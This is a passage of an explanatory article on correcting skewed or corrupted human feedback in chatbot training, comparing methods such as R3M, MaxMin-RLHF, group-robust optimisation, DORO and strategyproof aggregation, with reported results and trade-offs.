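Caps limit how many ratings a person contributes but not how extreme those ratings are. A median can withstand almost half the scores being arbitrarily wrong. A 10% trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of scores before averaging, can withstand up to a tenth at each end. Both methods assume that extreme scores carry little useful information.

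That assumption fails in the small-language example. The trimmed mean drops the five low scores, and the median stays close to 8. Even if 40 of the 100 people gave the answer a 2 and the other 60 averaged 8, the median would be about 7, while the ordinary average would fall to 5.6.

Medians and trimmed means are even less suitable for thumbs ratings. The median of a set of yes-or-no ratings is the majority's choice. Trimming a tenth of the ratings from each end changes 60% approval to 62.5%, and 5% approval to zero. A median works better when several people judge a question that has one right answer, such as how many factual errors an article contains.

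### Treating wrong votes as rare exceptions

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed a method called R3M that looks for mistaken votes during training. It adds a separate correction for each vote to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(recorded winner preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score gap + correction)))

A correction can account for a vote that doesn't fit the scores. Each unit of correction adds a penalty, lambda, to the training error, so most corrections stay at zero. A positive correction marks a vote as a suspected mistake.

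R3M's formula for the best correction implies that no vote can affect the scores by more than lambda. If lambda is 0.5, a vote that the model gave a 1% chance has an effect of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.99.

The same cap also reduces the influence of people who honestly disagree with the majority. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. Ordinary training would estimate an 80% chance that someone prefers A, but R3M with a lambda of 0.5 would estimate 87.5%, because it discounts all 20 votes for B as possible outliers.

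Bukharin and colleagues proved that R3M can recover the true scores about as accurately as training on clean data, provided that the number of wrong votes grows more slowly than the dataset. A minority that casts 20% of the votes will still cast 20% when the dataset is ten times larger, so the proof doesn't cover steady disagreement between groups.

The team tested R3M on simulated robots by corrupting the preference labels. It beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 combinations of task, type of error and error rate. In the hardest tests, which reversed a quarter of the labels on the clearest comparisons, R3M reached only 16% to 26% of the performance possible with the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for ordinary training.

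For language models, the researchers combined R3M with direct preference optimisation and applied it to two public datasets. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model:

| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ordinary training | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Win rate, R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Votes flagged as suspect | 1.2% | 10.8% |

With 800 test prompts per task, each win rate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the gains are promising but not large. On summaries, a simpler method did slightly better (62.6%). It trains once, discards doubtful votes and trains again, which takes twice the compute. Claude agreed with the flagged votes less often than with the others. This is consistent with their being mistakes, but an AI judge whose preferences match the majority's would also disagree with votes that merely reflect unusual taste.

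### Training for the worst-served group

If groups want different things, removing errors won't reconcile them. One response is to judge a model by how well it serves its worst-served group instead of by the average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in two stages:

1. Start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's votes, refit the models and repeat.
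2. Train the language model on the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst, checking again at each step which group that is.

The method doesn't need demographic labels, but it needs user IDs, enough votes from each person and a chosen number of groups. The team tested it using GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two contrasting sets of preferences. When the majority was ten times larger than the minority, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time. When the groups were equal in size, the figures were 67% and 70%.

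The team then compared trained models with their starting point for three pairs of simulated groups. The first number in each cell is the win rate for one group and the second is for the other, which was the minority in the 10:1 data:

| Pair | One reward, 10:1 data | One reward, equal data | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 45% | 56% / 52% | 58% / 60% |
| 2 | 54% / 46% | 54% / 54% | 55% / 56% |
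| 3 | 56% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 58% / 56% |

MaxMin did best for both groups in this comparison, but the team appears to have trained its reward models on equal numbers of users from each group. A single reward model trained on equal data gave the second group almost two-thirds of the average gain that MaxMin gave it over the 10:1 model. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the consistent pattern is better evidence than any one figure.

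Worst-group training works best when one answer can satisfy everyone. In a smaller experiment with movie reviews, 80% of the simulated votes favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while MaxMin training led to reviews that were both positive and short.

Styles X and Y don't allow such a compromise. A worst-group objective would use each style half the time, which would please 50% of each group. This would help group A compared with always using Y, but it would lower average satisfaction from 60% to 50%.

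*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no separate reward models, for cases where the developer knows each rater's group. During training, the method gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. It also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer groups differently.

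In simulations, the team compared worst-group training with weighting each vote inversely to the size of its group. The weights helped when the groups differed in size. They had no effect on equal-sized groups with different preferences, where worst-group training still reduced the largest error.

The team also trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on answers to international opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Worst-group training improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. But the training treated each country's most popular answer as the correct one, so it could serve a country better on average while ignoring minorities within it. Ramesh and colleagues say that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they describe a setting that controls this trade-off. They also say the method has little advantage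 when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn.

### Hard cases and bad data

Developers often don't know which groups people belong to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore give more weight to individual examples with high errors, assuming that a badly served group will produce many of them. Examples below an error threshold have no effect, and the effect of the others is proportional to their distance above it. If the threshold is 0.4, an example with an error of 1.5 has 11 times the effect of one with an error of 0.5.

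This remedy made people typing African-American English in the autocomplete experiment more satisfied and more likely to say they would keep using the system. In the team's simulation of repeated retraining, it also kept accuracy at about 80% over 500 rounds, whereas ordinary training nearly lost one group. Accuracy for a minority group remained at about 75% even when the group made up just 1% of the data.

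But a mistaken label also produces a high error. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their approach conflicts with the usual practice of rejecting outliers, and that an attacker could make false data look like data from a neglected minority. They left open whether one method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset about reoffending. This only slightly harmed ordinary training, but it made worst-case training much less accurate and less stable. Their method drops a small fraction of the examples with the highest errors from each batch, then focuses training on the highest-error examples that remain.

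The table shows the results for one version of worst-case training on about 269,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. The researchers defined 16 overlapping groups, including demographic ones:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| Worst-case | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| Worst-case, after dropping the highest errors | 90.5% | 68.0% |

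The combined method gained 3.4 points for the worst-served group and lost 1.6 on average, though each worst-group figure is uncertain by at least 2 points. On a dataset of photographs, dropping 0.5% of the data gave the best accuracy for the worst-served group, while dropping too much lowered both that group's accuracy and the average. A cut of 0.5% would leave most of the five people in the small-language example, but it could remove a group that supplied only 0.3% of the ratings.

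The method also needs demographic information. Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels but used them to choose the best settings and version of each model, which they found very hard to do without labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the DORO algorithm is not guaranteed to find a good answer and can fail even at estimating a simple average. Dropping high-error examples is risky if the model has already learned from bad data, because the good examples may then have the highest errors.

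### Separate models for different tastes

Worst-group training usually produces one compromise model for everyone. Personal reward models let the chatbot treat people differently, but most people give too few ratings to train their own model. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to address this shortage. One learns a set of features from everyone's ratings and estimates only how much each person values each feature. The other trains a separate reward model for each cluster of similar people.

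Both methods balance two kinds of error. A single model for everyone has plenty of data but is wrong for people with unusual tastes, while a model for one person fits that person's tastes but may learn chance patterns from a few votes. Models for clusters of people fall between these extremes and work best when people fall into a few distinct types. The annotators simulated by GPT-4 did, and Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorted all of them correctly within four rounds.

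Real people may be harder to group. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, grouped 21 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of their choices, and separate models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three accuracies are close to chance, so the gains of about one percentage point are weak evidence for clustering.

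The clusters may not have been real. When the researchers described each worker with eight numbers, the most similar pair they listed had a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of eight numbers, about one pair would be at least that similar. When the researchers used 16 numbers, the most similar pair they listed was a different one, with a similarity of 0.45.

Personal models also leave out people who never rate answers. The developer still has to choose a default for them, and the obvious source is pooled feedback from people who do rate. Personalisation can help a model learn which users reward harmful answers, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments, so the developer needs to limit what any group's ratings can change.

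### Personal requests and general corrections

A developer can respond to some disagreement without building a model of the user. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the chatbot should change that recipe without making vegan pasta the default for everyone.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used one language model to find critical feedback in real English conversations and another to classify whether that feedback should apply to everyone asking the same question. The second model classified 47.9% of the feedback as feedback that should apply to everyone. A person checked 165 of its classifications and found 86.1% correct and 7.3% wrong, and couldn't judge the rest.

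By this measure, about half of the critical feedback would be misleading if a developer used it to train a model for everyone. The filter's mistakes could still be concentrated in one group. A complaint that a medical answer ignores the drugs available in the user's country may look like a personal request, but the correction could apply to millions of people. A developer could use such feedback only for users in that country instead of applying it to everyone or discarding it.

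### Incentives to exaggerate

Corrections can give people a reason to misreport their opinions. Suppose a developer sets a chatbot's warmth on a scale from 0 to 10, and five users want 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6. If the person who wants 7 asks for 10, the average rises to 6.6, closer to what they want. The median would stay at 6, and that person could change it only by asking for less than 6, which would move it further from 7.

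In pairwise votes, people can exaggerate a preference by always choosing the warmer answer, for example, when they would honestly choose it 60% of the time. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters can gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF and under a second method, which maximises average welfare. With worst-group training, for example, a group can attract more of the training by pretending to be dissatisfied.

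The team showed that a single dishonest rater can make the result of the welfare-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. If that feature tends to accompany what the rater wants, the method can choose answers that the other raters dislike.

Preventing all such manipulation can greatly reduce raters' overall welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any method that never rewards lying has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for k raters, or 1% for 100 raters. The proof relies on the classic result that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person's wishes or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

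The worst case needn't occur in practice. The team's method estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With many raters and enough varied data from each, raters gain little by lying and the result is close to the best possible. But the method assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, which may be impossible if making an answer shorter also makes it less detailed. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels.

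How much raters can exaggerate depends on the form of the feedback. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that if raters always choose decisively and can misreport only which answer they prefer, ordinary training approaches a rule they can't manipulate.

Park and colleagues propose attaching costs to people's reports so that honesty becomes their best strategy. That could work with paid annotators, but charging ordinary users for a thumbs-down would probably drive most of them away. These results are theoretical and don't show how many users try to influence a chatbot with dishonest feedback.

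### Choosing a correction

A developer should inspect unusual ratings before changing or deleting them. In the small-language example, this means reading the five conversations and noticing that all five used the same language. The developer can then look for the likely cause and choose a correction to match:

| What the developer finds | Correction to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A group rates too rarely, but its raters are typical of it | Weighting | More noise |
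| Raters differ from silent members of their group | Follow-up or a recruited panel | Some people still won't respond |
| A few people supply most of the ratings | A cap per user | Losing expert or specialised feedback |
| A few labels are wrong | R3M or another robust method | Treating dissent as error |
| Groups want different answers | Separate answers or worst-group training | Lower average satisfaction, or targeting of vulnerable users |
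| A request applies only to one person | Keep it for that person | Missing a wider problem |
| The product fails for one group | Fix the fault | Other groups may lose out |

The five low scores point to a fault in the product. Giving them more weight might help a reward model detect the fault, but improving the chatbot's command of the language would address it directly.

Asking people for reasons makes the cause easier to identify. Chua and colleagues asked participants to explain briefly why they accepted or rejected each answer. When the researchers kept one winner per prompt, the first of three answers won 57 times and the third won 14. But a majority accepted the first answer for 79 prompts and the third for 73. Part of the first answer's lead probably came from how the researchers broke ties, because the second answer received more total acceptances than the first. A developer who saw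 only the winners could dismiss the third answer's support as noise.

In *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations*, Fleisig (2026) also treats disagreement as useful information for training and evaluation. One model in the dissertation predicts individual annotators' ratings and identifies the group that a text targets. A developer could use such a model to check whether the people most affected by an answer object to it, even if they are a small share of the raters.

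After correcting the data, the developer should compare the old and new models separately for each group, using ratings that were not used to choose the correction. Automated judges need checking too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had language models revise answers with and without users' feedback, then examined real conversations where only the revision made with feedback seemed to fix the problem. A stronger AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when a large model had written both versions, and 54% when a small one had. The exact percentages are uncertain because people agreed only weakly with the AI system that decided whether a problem was fixed in these conversations.

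Small groups need extra data at this stage, because five ratings are too few to tell whether a repair worked. The developer would have to recruit more speakers of the small language, including some who had stopped using the chatbot because it failed them.
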